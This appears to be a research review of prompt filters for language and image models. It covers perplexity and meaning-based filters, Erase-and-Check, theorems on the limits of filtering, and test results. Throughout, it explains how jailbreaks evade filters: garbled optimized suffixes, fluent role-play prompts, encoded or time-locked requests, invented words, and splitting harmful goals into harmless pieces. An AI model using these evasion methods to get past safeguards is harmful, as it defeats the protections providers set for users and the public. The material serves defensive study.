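# Flagging unnatural text or reading meaning: the evidence on prompt filters for language and image models

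## What the filters measure, and why optimized prompts look strange

A prompt filter is a program that screens what people type into an AI system, or what the system produces in reply, and blocks material the provider does not want to deliver. Companies use these filters with large language models, which write text, and image generators, which turn written descriptions into pictures. Developers also train language models to refuse harmful requests, but some inputs, called jailbreaks, still get a model to produce what its provider meant it to refuse. Filters are a further barrier against jailbreaks.

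People write many jailbreaks by hand, in ordinary prose. An optimized prompt comes from an automated search for wording that makes a jailbreak succeed, and it often looks like gibberish. This suggested a simple defence, the unnaturalness filter, which flags improbable or garbled text regardless of what it asks for. A meaning-based filter tries to judge what a prompt asks for, however it is written. An output-side classifier inspects the text or image that the model has produced rather than the prompt.

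### Where a filter can sit

A request to a language model starts as a string of characters. Software groups the characters into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and assigns each token a list of numbers called an embedding. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) describes this as common practice for feeding text to a neural network. The model then transforms these numbers layer by layer, producing intermediate values called activations. From the last layer, it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, and repeats until the response is complete.

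A filter can act at any of these points. Filters on the prompt text include lists of banned words, tests for garbled writing, and guard models, which are separate models trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Filters can also work on the prompt's embedding or on the activations inside the model. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) gives two examples of filters that use internal signals: JBShield, which detects jailbreaks from the model's internal representations, and GradSafe, which uses gradients (measures of how a model's score would shift if its internal settings changed slightly). Finally, a filter can check the response before the user receives it. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of jailbreak filters, calls these stages pre-processing, intra-processing and post-processing.

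A prompt filter can stop a request before the main model runs. A filter on activations needs access to the model's internals, which outside customers of a commercial model do not have. An output classifier has to wait until the model has produced something, but it directly inspects what the provider wants to prevent.

Image generators process prompts differently. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes the process for Stable Diffusion, the open model on which most of this research relies. A text encoder called CLIP turns the prompt into an embedding. A second network starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps, guided at each step by the embedding, and a decoder converts the result into pixels. A provider can check the prompt's words, its embedding or the finished picture. *SneakyPrompt* (Yang, Hui and colleagues,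 2023) adds a type that combines text and image, such as Stable Diffusion's own filter, which compares the embedding of the finished picture with stored text embeddings of 17 unsafe concepts. Some developers also alter the generator so that it no longer draws a banned concept, but this changes the model rather than filtering requests.

### Perplexity

Most unnaturalness filters rest on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, define it for a text x of t tokens as

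PPL(x) = exp[ −(1/t) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ]

where the sum runs over all t tokens and p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) is the probability that the model gives to token i after the tokens before it. In words, it is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token.

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The negative base-2 logarithms are 1, 2, 3 and 2, their average is 2, and the perplexity is 2² = 4. Another base would give the same perplexity, as long as the logarithm and the exponential both used it. On average, the text was as hard to predict as a series of choices among four equally likely tokens. If the last token had a probability of 1/4,096 instead, the four values would be 1, 2, 3 and 12, the average 4.5, and the perplexity about 23.

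A perplexity filter flags every prompt whose perplexity exceeds a threshold. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) sets the threshold on the logarithm of perplexity, which is equivalent because the two rise together. Because perplexity is averaged over the whole prompt, ordinary text in a long prompt can hide one strange stretch, so some filters use windowed perplexity, computed over short stretches.

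A prompt's perplexity also depends on the model that scores it. Alon and Kamfonas used GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019. A different model would give the same prompt a different score, so a threshold of 1,000 means little unless one knows which model produced the scores. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) objects to perplexity from language models partly because the values are not comparable across models.

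### Embeddings and cosine similarity

Perplexity concerns the sequence of tokens. An embedding is meant to capture something closer to content: training tends to give related texts similar lists of numbers, and a text encoder produces such a list for a whole prompt as well as for single tokens. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which treats each list as an arrow and compares the directions of the two arrows:

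cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and the bottom multiplies the arrows' lengths. The result is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for opposite arrows. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96. The calculation is the same for real embeddings, which have hundreds of entries. An embedding-distance check flags a prompt if its embedding is too close to a banned concept or, in other designs, too far from ordinary prompts.

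### Why a search produces odd text

An automated search changes tokens in a candidate prompt, measures how the target model responds, and keeps the changes that bring the response closer to what the attacker wants. The search does not score how fluent the prompt is. *A Closer Look at Adversarial Suffix Learning for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2025) gives this as the reason the strings that such searches add to a request have no concrete meaning. The paper applies this explanation to its own method and to GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), the search that Zou and colleagues published in 2023 and that most later work uses as its standard example.

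Almost all possible token strings are gibberish, as a rough count shows. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about 10⁹⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens. If ordinary prose has a perplexity of around 30, roughly 30²⁰ of those strings, or somewhat under 10³⁰, read like prose. A search with no preference for readable strings will therefore hardly ever find a readable jailbreak by accident. That does not make readable jailbreaks rare in any useful sense, since people write them all the time.

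Optimized prompts look strange for reasons that have little to do with harm. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) used a GCG search to find garbled strings that make a model continue as it would after a harmless natural prompt, such as a sentence from a children's story or a request for a web address. These strings relied on tokens that are rare in the training data. Their tokens were also more evenly distributed than those of natural prompts. On a scale where 1 means that every token occurs equally often, the garbled prompts for Pythia-1.4B scored 0.93 and the natural ones 0.80. The researchers suggest, but do not prove, that models have learned rare tokens less thoroughly and that these tokens therefore give the search a stronger signal.

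Simple classifiers trained on the models' activations also separated the garbled prompts from the natural ones with high accuracy, even though both led to similar output. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) had already found that text that looks like nonsense to a person can act on a model as a fairly precise instruction. Its garbled prompts reproduced a model's behaviour more closely than GPT-4's attempts to reconstruct the original prompt in plain language, and many also worked on other models.

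Attacks on image generators often search in the text encoder's space. Several of the attacks that Zhang and colleagues survey look for a prompt whose embedding, or whose resulting picture, has a high cosine similarity to the banned content, and most of the attacks on word filters also exclude words associated with that content. The final prompt may then share no words with the concept it evokes. In a harmless example, Yang and colleagues put a filter that blocked cats and dogs in front of DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator. Their search replaced the animals' names with invented words, and the generator still drew cats and dogs.

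Some of these prompts are partly meaningful. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (2023) searched for prompts that would recreate a given picture and found mixtures of gibberish and real words. For one picture, the real words included "milkyway" and "campfire", its two main elements. Still, in the survey by Zhang and colleagues, nearly all the attacks aimed at forbidden images produced ungrammatical prompts, and the four exceptions used a language model to write them. *Metaphor-based Jailbreak Attacks on Text-to-Image Models* (2025) attributes the meaningless invented words and high perplexity of some earlier attacks to a lack of fluency constraints, and reports that newer attacks use language models to write fluent prompts.

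The strangeness is therefore typical of one family of methods. Jain and colleagues write only that unconstrained attacks "typically" give gibberish. Perplexity varies even within this family. The method in *A Closer Look at Adversarial Suffix Learning for Jailbreaking LLMs* reached lower perplexity than GCG, although it wasn't designed to, because it favoured tokens related to formatting. An attacker can also target low perplexity directly by adding a fluency constraint, a requirement that the prompt read as ordinary text.

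### Improbable text and harmful requests

"Is this text improbable?" and "does this text ask for harm?" are separate questions, and the answers occur in every combination.

| | Harmless request | Harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary text** | "What time does the library open on Sunday?" | "Write an email that tricks my neighbour into sending me her bank password." |
| **Improbable text** | A pasted line of computer code, followed by "why error" | The same request for a fraudulent email, followed by a garbled string from an automated search |

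An unnaturalness filter flags the bottom row, and a perfect meaning-based filter would flag the right-hand column. The two filters agree on the library example and on the garbled request for a fraudulent email.

Many real prompts fall into the other two cells. Alon and Kamfonas found high perplexity in harmless prompts that contained code, mathematics, foreign words or misspellings, especially when the prompts were very short, and some scored ten times higher than the attacks. Handwritten jailbreaks scored like regular text. Jain and colleagues set their filter's threshold at the highest perplexity found in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests in plain wording, so all of those requests passed by design and the filter was meant to catch only the garbled additions. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which deals with malicious instructions hidden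 in material such as emails, predicts that a perplexity filter will work only on attacks that humans cannot interpret.

Reading for meaning is harder than the table suggests. *SafeGuider* (2025), which presents a filter for image generators, gives examples of harmless prompts that contain words such as "nude" and "gunshot", and of harmful prompts made up entirely of innocent words. A list of banned words would block the first kind and allow the second. A meaning-based filter has to work out the request from the whole text, and an attacker can try to make that difficult.

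### How researchers score filters

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that get past the defences and obtain the forbidden output. Wang and colleagues stress that an attack must do both, so they separately report how many attacks pass the filter. If a filter lets through 40% of attacks and the model complies with half of those, the attack success rate is 20%. The filter blocked 60% of the attacks, and the model did not comply with another 20%.

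The false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that a filter flags. Because attacks are rare, even a low rate can mean that most flagged prompts are harmless. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 prompts are attacks, and a filter with a 1% false positive rate catches 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless prompts, so about nine in ten flags are mistakes.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. AUROC describes a detector without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A detector with a high AUROC may still be unusable if the threshold that catches most attacks also flags too many ordinary customers' prompts.

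These figures are all hard to compare across papers. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on attack success rates that do not measure the same thing. For example, an attack that works 5% of the time on a single try works about 40% of the time if the attacker gets ten independent tries and needs only one success.

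The design of the test matters at least as much. A fixed test uses attacks made without regard to the filter, often a published collection of old jailbreaks. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows the filter and adjusts to it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences of various kinds with attacks tuned to each one. Most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. A low success rate in a fixed test is therefore evidence that a filter stops attackers who ignore it, but only weak evidence that it stops attackers who adapt to it.

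Researchers disagree about how much a provider should worry about determined attackers. Jain and colleagues think that assuming an attacker fully knows the defence is too strict a test for many real settings, since companies keep their filters and model parameters secret. They value a defence if it makes attacks require far more resources. Nasr and colleagues reply in effect that a defence that can be broken in a day on rented hardware is not secure by the normal standards of computer security. Secrecy also protects less than one might hope, because an attacker can learn by trial and error even with the weakest access they define, which is seeing only the model's final output.

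## What theory says a filter can and cannot detect

### Perplexity as a test of typicality

Information theorists call a long text typical of a source if its average surprise per token is close to the source's average. A perplexity filter applies half of this test, using a language model in place of the source. It flags text whose average surprise is too high but not text whose average is too low, such as one word repeated a hundred times.

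A prompt that passes the filter belongs to a limited set of strings. If a prompt of t tokens has a perplexity of at most τ, the scoring model assigns it a probability of at least 1/τᵗ. The probabilities of all t-token strings add up to 1, so at most τᵗ strings can pass. With a threshold of 1,000, at most 10⁶⁰ of the roughly 10⁹⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens can pass, so the filter rejects nearly everything a blind search could produce.

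Perplexity doesn't measure harm, so it is a clue to harm only if attackers happen to write improbable text. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) states that perplexity filtering relies on attacks lying in the high-perplexity tail. Whether they do depends on the attackers' methods, which can change. Lowering the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because a threshold low enough to catch an ordinary-sounding attack also flags every harmless prompt with perplexity at least as high.

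### How much room a fluency constraint leaves

The same kind of count shows how many strings an attacker can still choose from when writing fluently. The 10⁹⁰ possible strings are about 2²⁹⁹, or 15 bits of choice per token. Suppose fluent text leaves 3 bits per token, equivalent to choosing among eight equally likely continuations each time. This is a perplexity of 8, much stricter than the 30 assumed earlier for ordinary prose, and it leaves about 2⁶⁰ strings.

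The constraint leaves only one string in every 2²³⁹, but that is still about 10¹⁸ strings. A program that checked a billion per second would need about 37 years to check them all. At 40 tokens, the same assumption leaves 2¹²⁰ strings.

This count doesn't show that any of the remaining strings is a working attack, because that depends on how common working attacks are. If one string in 2⁵⁰ worked, and fluent strings were as likely to work as any others, about a thousand fluent attacks would exist. At one in 2⁷⁰, there would probably be none. There is also no reason to assume that fluent and garbled strings are equally likely to work. The rare tokens that Melamed and colleagues found in optimized prompts suggest that searches succeed partly by using text that a fluency constraint forbids. But handwritten jailbreaks show that some fluent attacks work, and *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial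 Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) cites two automated methods that evade perplexity filters with natural-looking text. Finding out how often such methods succeed requires experiments.

### A guarantee against removable attacks

Kumar and colleagues wanted a defence that would hold against attacks nobody had yet invented. Their method, Erase-and-Check, ignores how strange the text looks. It assumes that the attacker starts with a harmful request and adds up to d tokens at the end. The method then works as follows:

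1. A safety filter, which can be any classifier of harmful requests, checks the whole prompt.
2. The method deletes the last token and runs the filter again, then deletes the last two tokens, and so on up to d.
3. If the filter flags any of these versions, the method flags the prompt.

Suppose the attacker adds six tokens and d is 10. The version with six tokens deleted is the original request, with nothing added. If the filter recognises that request, the method flags the prompt, whatever the six tokens were. For a harmful request P and an added string α of at most d tokens, this gives

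Pr[Erase-and-Check flags P + α] ≥ Pr[the filter flags P]

and the same inequality holds for averages over a set of harmful requests. The method never has to list the possible suffixes, whose number grows exponentially with their length.

The detection rate on bare requests is therefore a guaranteed minimum under attack, and researchers can measure it without running any attacks. Kumar and colleagues measured 92% on the 520 requests in AdvBench, with the language model Llama 2 as the filter. DistilBERT, a small classifier they trained for the purpose, caught all 120 of its test requests. When they used the GCG search to attack the DistilBERT filter without the deletions, 12 added tokens were enough to reduce its detection rate to zero.

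Each deletion also gives the filter another chance to flag a harmless prompt by mistake. If a filter wrongly flagged 1% of texts and its mistakes were independent, checking 21 versions of each prompt would flag 19% of harmless prompts. The mistakes are not independent, because the versions overlap, and the measured rates were much lower. With up to 20 deletions, the filter wrongly flagged 3% of harmless prompts when it used Llama 2 and 2% when it used DistilBERT. However, these prompts were short general-knowledge questions that ChatGPT wrote on subjects such as solar energy and Halloween. Long prompts, or harmless prompts about crime or medicine, could well produce more false alarms.

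The method can also handle text added elsewhere in the prompt, but the number of versions rises steeply. The table gives the count for a prompt of 100 tokens, up to six of which the attacker may have added.

| Where the added tokens may be | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 7 |
| In one block anywhere | 586 |
| Scattered anywhere | About 1.3 billion |

Checking for six scattered tokens took DistilBERT 28 seconds per prompt, even on the short test prompts. Kumar and colleagues therefore offer faster variants, one of which checks only a random sample of the versions of each prompt. It caught more than 90% of GCG attacks while checking 30% of the versions, but it comes with no guarantee.

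The guarantee holds only if deleting part of the prompt restores a request that the filter recognises. If an attacker rewrites the request itself, for example as a scene in a story, the harm lies in the meaning of the whole text and there is no added part to remove, so the theorem does not apply. Erase-and-Check may still flag such a prompt, but only if the filter recognises the rewritten text or a shortened version of it. Pratap and colleagues tested the method on fluent jailbreaks and found that deleting more text did not change how many succeeded. Kumar and colleagues themselves leave attacks that change the original request to future work.

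The 92% figure is also an average over requests that the attacker did not choose. The filter missed about one in twelve of these plainly worded requests, which had nothing added to them. An attacker who can try several wordings needs only one that the filter misses, and the guarantee does not protect against that.

### Filters with less computing power than the model

When the harm lies in the meaning of the whole text, a filter has to interpret the prompt about as well as the model does. Filters are usually much smaller than the models they protect, because a large filter would add cost and delay. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that this difference can make reliable filtering impossible. For any sufficiently varied supply of harmless prompts, someone could build a language model, and a way of generating harmful prompts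 for it, such that no filter running much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. The result covers every fast filter, whether it checks style or meaning. Perplexity filters also fail, because the harmful prompts are statistically like ordinary ones.

The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of time to solve, however many processors work on them. A model with enough time can uncover a request hidden in such a puzzle, but a faster filter cannot. Nobody has proved that these puzzles exist, but cryptographers have proposed several since 1996, so the assumption is fairly safe. The proof also requires harmless prompts to be varied. A general chatbot easily meets this requirement, but a service that accepted only a few fixed questions would not.

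It is less clear whether the gap in computing power is large enough for the theorem to apply. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, the conference version of the paper, point out that Meta's guard model Llama Guard 4 has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models. But if the model takes t steps that must happen in order, the theorem covers only filters that take fewer than roughly t^ε steps, where ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If ε were 1/2 and the model took a million steps, the filter would have to take fewer than roughly a thousand. A guard model that does a tenth of the main model's work may therefore be too powerful for the theorem to cover.

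The gap may be wider in models that reason at length before they answer. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) notes that a filter typically makes a few calls to a model or runs a light classifier, while the main model can carry out a long chain of computation. Some properties of a prompt may become evident only during that chain. A provider could narrow this gap by letting the filter reason too, but that would take more time and money.

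The theorem's most important assumption is that someone has built the model specially to uncover and obey concealed requests. In *Lecture 18*, their notes on an MIT class that Gluch taught, Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) state that the result does not show that an arbitrary deployed model is open to jailbreaks. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) presents the result much more broadly, as holding for any filter-based system.

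Ball and colleagues concede that their model may seem contrived, and they give two main replies. The first is that an outside body that cannot inspect a model needs a filter that works for every possible model, so a single counterexample defeats the general claim. This is convincing for a regulator or customer with no reason to trust the model, but less so for a company filtering a model it trained itself. The second is that weaknesses that looked artificial in theory have later led to real attacks. In 2016, for example, someone exploited a seemingly contrived flaw in Ethereum smart contracts to steal more than $60 million.

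They also tested ordinary models. Of 1,097 jailbreak prompts, the guard model Llama Guard 2 missed 34% and Google's ShieldGemma missed 79%. When the researchers encoded the prompts, the miss rates rose to as much as 88% for Llama Guard 2 and 92% for ShieldGemma. A miss means that a prompt passed the input filter, whether or not a model then obeyed it. ShieldGemma missed most of the prompts even without encoding, so a lack of computing power for decoding cannot explain most of its failures.

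Quanta Magazine reports that Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues successfully used a similar disguise against Google's Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. The magazine attributes the failures to filters too weak to decode the requests. Ball and colleagues describe the same safeguards as built into the models, so the attacks are not clear evidence about separate filters. Encoded text tends to look improbable, so an unnaturalness filter might well catch it. The theorem's prompts avoid looking improbable, but only because the specially built model can read them.

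The theorem does not cover a filter as powerful as the model it protects. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026) tested such a filter by using a second copy of each protected model. Across 11 models and 100 harmful requests, an average of 2% of the prompts from one type of jailbreak passed the filter, and about 1% obtained the forbidden output. More computing power therefore seems to help against some attacks, but it cannot help when the text does not show the intent. For example, either a carer or a poisoner could ask which medicines are dangerous together.

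Ball and colleagues conclude that a filter needs computing resources comparable to the model's and access to the model's internals. The theorem supports only part of this, because it shows that much weaker outside filters can fail but not whether an equally powerful one would succeed. Marinov and Fitzgerald note that an attacker might fool an equally powerful filter with inputs designed for it, and that such a filter would itself need to be made safe. They add that a provider with a trustworthy filter as capable as the model could use it in place of the model.

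The researchers also prove a limit on output filters that applies even when the filter has more computing power than the model. The proof assumes that an output's harm becomes apparent only through a much longer process, such as its effects in the world. Their example is a complicated business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. They accept that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. The theorem is therefore a better guide to plans whose consequences even experts would struggle to foresee than to outputs such as openly worded instructions for a crime.

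### Disguised outputs and divided requests

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, give three arguments against relying on "semantic censorship", their term for any attempt to permit or block text according to its meaning. They do not assume that the filter is weaker than the model.

Their argument about programs uses Rice's theorem, a 1953 result which implies that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour is permitted. Since language models read and write programs, no filter can judge all of those programs correctly. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that this strictly applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory, but they reply that real programs are also hard to judge, as decades of work on virus detection have shown. Even so, a filter need not decide every case. It can block any program it cannot classify,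 though it will then refuse some harmless ones.

Their argument about outputs does apply to texts of limited length. Suppose a user can ask the model to transform its answer in a way that only the user knows how to reverse, as with encryption. Any innocent-looking output might then be an encoded forbidden text. To block everything the user could turn back into forbidden text, a filter that has access only to the output must block every output or none.

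This requires a model that carries out the transformation accurately. The paper notes that language models of the time often made arithmetic mistakes, but that tools for running code could fix this. Such tools are now common, so the assumption is easier to meet than in 2023. The filter must also have no information about the transformation. A filter that reads the prompt as well as the output may detect the user's request for it, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that their strict result does not cover such filters.

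The argument about divided requests is the hardest to answer. A user can split a harmful goal into harmless requests, send each in a separate conversation, and combine the answers. Glukhov and colleagues call these requests "mosaic prompts". Their main example is malicious software, whose functions can each have legitimate uses. A filter could classify every request and answer correctly and still fail to prevent the harm, because no single text contains it. A larger filter or access to the model's internals would not help as long as the filter checks each conversation alone.

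The user has to know how to divide the task and reassemble the results, although the model may supply some of that knowledge. Glukhov and colleagues illustrate this limit with the extreme case of a model that supplies single letters. It gives no real help, because anyone who can arrange the letters into a forbidden text already knows the text. The danger is greatest when the pieces are hard to produce and easy to combine, and it has to be assessed case by case.

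A provider could allow only prompts and outputs it had approved in advance, and check every combination. This would work in principle but would reduce the model to something like a large lookup table. Glukhov and colleagues instead recommend treating misuse as a computer security problem, with measures such as monitoring users and controlling which data and tools they can reach through the model. By monitoring users, a provider could connect requests that look harmless individually, if the attacker makes them all from an account the provider can follow.

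## Tests of unnaturalness filters on fixed sets of jailbreaks

Researchers have collected fixed sets of real jailbreaks and scored how improbable the text of each one is. In these tests, the filters flagged nearly all of the garbled attacks and few or none of the fluent ones.

### The first tests

Alon and Kamfonas published their test in August 2023, about a month after the GCG search appeared. They ran the search for 50 hours on one graphics processor and collected 1,407 prompts, each a harmful request followed by a machine-made suffix. For comparison, they gathered 79 handwritten jailbreaks and about 175,000 harmless prompts, including messages people had sent to GPT-4, reading-comprehension questions and requests for Python code.

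Nearly 90% of the machine-made prompts had a perplexity above 1,000 under GPT-2, and almost all the others scored above 200. The few exceptions scored below 18 because they still ended in the row of repeated punctuation marks from which the search starts, and repetition is easy to predict. Alon and Kamfonas set these prompts aside because nobody had shown that they worked.

The best single perplexity threshold was 997, but using a threshold alone risked flagging too many harmless prompts. Many of the harmless prompts with very high perplexity were only a few words long, whereas the attacks were long because each added a suffix to a complete request. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on both perplexity and length in tokens, which can learn to flag high perplexity in long prompts but not in short ones. On prompts held back from training, it caught 355 of 359 machine-made attacks,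 and the paper's accuracy scores imply about one false alarm among roughly 26,000 harmless prompts. It caught none of the 23 handwritten jailbreaks.

The near-perfect result on machine-made attacks partly reflects how Alon and Kamfonas built the test. All of those attacks came from one program run with its default settings, and the harmless test prompts came from the same collections as the harmless training prompts. The researchers also counted every prompt with a harmful aim as an attack, whether or not it would have worked on a model.

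Jain and colleagues measured both whether the attacks worked and whether the filter caught them. They used GCG against five open models of about seven billion parameters each. Without a filter, the attack succeeded on 96% of requests to Guanaco, 79% to Vicuna and only 4% to ChatGLM. A filter on whole-prompt perplexity let through at most 1% of the attack prompts for any model, and a filter on windowed perplexity let through none. In a separate adaptive test, attackers who aimed for low perplexity got past the filters more often.

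### Finding a short strange stretch

Whole-prompt perplexity worked in these tests because the suffix made up a large part of each prompt. It can miss a few strange tokens in a longer prompt. Suppose a prompt has 60 ordinary tokens with 2 bits of surprise each (the model gave each a probability of 1/4) and 4 strange tokens with 14 bits each. The total is 60 × 2 + 4 × 14 = 176 bits, or 2.75 bits per token, so the perplexity is 2^2.75, or about 7. Without the strange tokens, it would be 4. A threshold between 4 and 7 would be useless because ordinary prose often scores far higher. A window that covers only the four strange tokens has a perplexity of 2¹⁴, or 16,384.

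In practice, nobody knows in advance where a strange stretch will begin or how long it will be. A ten-token window that contains the four strange tokens and six ordinary ones has a perplexity of about 111. If the strange tokens are split evenly between two such windows, each window has a perplexity of only about 21. Jain and colleagues cut each prompt into consecutive ten-token blocks, so their filter can lose part of the signal this way. The filter in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* avoids the problem by sliding an eight-token window along the prompt.

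Shorter windows reduce dilution, but they also make it more likely that one rare name or typing error will trigger the filter. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*, dealt with this by judging each token together with its neighbours. Their method labels every token as ordinary (c = 0) or adversarial (c = 1) and chooses the labels with the lowest total cost:

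cost = −Σ [(1 − cᵢ) log p₀,ᵢ + cᵢ log p₁] + λ Σ |cᵢ₊₁ − cᵢ| + μ Σ cᵢ

Here p₀,ᵢ is the probability that a language model gives to token i, and p₁ is the probability of drawing that token at random from all printable tokens. The first term favours the adversarial label wherever p₁ is higher than p₀,ᵢ. The second term adds λ each time the label changes from one token to the next. The third slightly lowers or raises the penalty for the adversarial label, depending on how common one expects attacks to be.

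By default, each change of label subtracts 20 points from the score, and each adversarial label adds 1. Flagging one rare word in the middle of a sentence takes two changes, so the word would have to supply more than 39 points of evidence, which almost no single token can do. Flagging a 20-token suffix at the end of a prompt takes only one change, and its 20 adversarial labels offset the whole penalty. The method therefore flags the suffix if its tokens are even slightly more likely overall under a random draw than under the language model.

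This method needed only the smallest version of GPT-2, which runs on an ordinary processor, to separate all 107 GCG prompts from all 107 comparison prompts. But the comparison prompts were plainly worded English requests from the same source, without a suffix, so the perfect score is no evidence of how often the method would flag computer code, other languages or ordinary users' messages.

### Fluent jailbreaks

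*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* tested one filter on both garbled and fluent attacks. The filter calculates perplexity from counts of neighbouring token pairs in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, forum posts and code. The researchers set the threshold to pass 99.9% of natural text. The figures below are success rates, averaged over ten open models, for attacks that took no account of the filter.

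| Attack | Text it produces | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | Garbled | 89% | 0% |
| GCG | Garbled | 28% | 1% |
| AutoDAN | Designed to be fluent | 22% | 16% |
| PAIR | Designed to be fluent | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | Designed to be fluent | 10% | 9% |

The filter stopped the garbled attacks almost completely and had little effect on the others. It would still help a provider that faced only these five attacks, because the success rate of the strongest would fall from 89% to 16%. That benefit depends on fluent attacks remaining weaker than garbled ones and on attackers continuing to ignore the filter.

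An August 2026 audit by Pratap and colleagues tested only fluent jailbreaks. Its 100 prompts came from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, GitHub and Discord, and from the researchers themselves. Most relied on devices such as role-play, invented characters and hypothetical scenarios. The researchers ran each prompt on six open models of 14 to 35 billion parameters and applied a perplexity detector at five thresholds, which gave 3,000 records. The detector raised no perplexity alarm for any record, although 346 were successful jailbreaks.

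This is consistent with Alon and Kamfonas's classifier missing the 23 handwritten jailbreaks, but it is weaker evidence than 3,000 separate prompts would provide. The 3,000 records contain only 100 prompts, each repeated 30 times. If 100 prompts drawn at random from a population raise no alarm, a standard statistical rule gives an upper limit of about 3% on the share of that population that would. For 3,000 separate prompts, the limit would be 0.1%. The prompts were also not a random sample. Pratap and colleagues define the jailbreaks they study as fluent text with perplexity in the ordinary range, so a perplexity filter had little chance of catching any.

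The researchers also used their own version of the detector, so they did not directly repeat Alon and Kamfonas's filter or Jain and colleagues'. Their detector calculated a ratio between tokens over a sliding ten-token window, with thresholds from 2 to 10. They also report that a token-ratio heuristic filtered another 803 records in which nothing crossed a threshold, but do not explain how this fits with the absence of alarms. They did not measure how often the detector would flag harmless prompts.

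The audit shows that working jailbreaks of this kind are easy to find in public, but how well they work depends heavily on the model. With no filter, four of the six models refused all 100 prompts. IBM's Granite 4.1 accounts for about three quarters of the 346 successes.

### Filters proposed since 2025

Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, tried to detect machine-made suffixes fluent enough to have ordinary perplexity. Their filter uses entropy, which measures how uncertain a model's prediction of the next token is. They expected a suffix to raise entropy slightly but persistently, even if no single token stood out.

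The filter first finds the typical entropy in the system prompt, the fixed instructions that a developer places before the user's text. It then expresses the entropy at each of the user's tokens as a score Z, the distance above or below that typical value, and keeps a running total:

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Zₜ)

It raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold. The effect of a single score of 3 soon disappears if the next few scores are negative. Twenty tokens in a row that each score 0.5 raise W to 10.

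To test this, Alshaalan and Rodrigues assembled 1,012 attacks of five types, most of them designed to be fluent, and 1,012 harmless prompts chosen to have similar perplexity to the fluent attacks. As intended, whole-prompt perplexity performed at about chance on this set, with an AUROC of 0.46 to 0.51 across six models. The best windowed filter for each model reached 0.77 to 0.91, but the best window length varied from 1 to 15 tokens. The new filter reached 0.82 to 0.91. It did better than the best windowed filter on four models, about the same on one and worse on one.

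Most of the improvement came from the running total rather than from entropy. On one model, a running total of ordinary token surprise had an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.88 for entropy. Machine-made suffixes that look ordinary on average can still leave a statistical trace, at least when the attacker has not tried to remove it. Alshaalan and Rodrigues acknowledge that attackers could search for suffixes that keep entropy steady. They also tested only suffixes added to a request, not jailbreaks written as a single story or role-play.

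Khachaturov and Mullins (2025), in *Adversarial Suffix Filtering*, trained a classifier to recognise suffixes instead of measuring how surprising the text is. One small model divides the prompt into sentence-like segments, and another labels each segment as normal or as part of a suffix. They trained the second model on ordinary instructions combined with suffixes from a collection of about 419,000. The system then deletes the segments labelled as suffixes and passes the rest of the prompt to the main model. Like Erase-and-Check, it tries to recover the original request, but it leaves the main model to refuse that request.

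The main test of the system used harmful requests with up to 20 machine-made suffixes each, and counted an attack as successful if any suffix worked. The system reduced the success rate from 81.1% to 1.8% for Llama 2 and from 92.1% to 16.9% for GPT-3.5. Another test used 50 requests and two attack variants that other researchers had designed to evade perplexity filters. Against GPT-3.5, the success rate fell from 80% to 18% for one variant and from 78% to 16% for the other.

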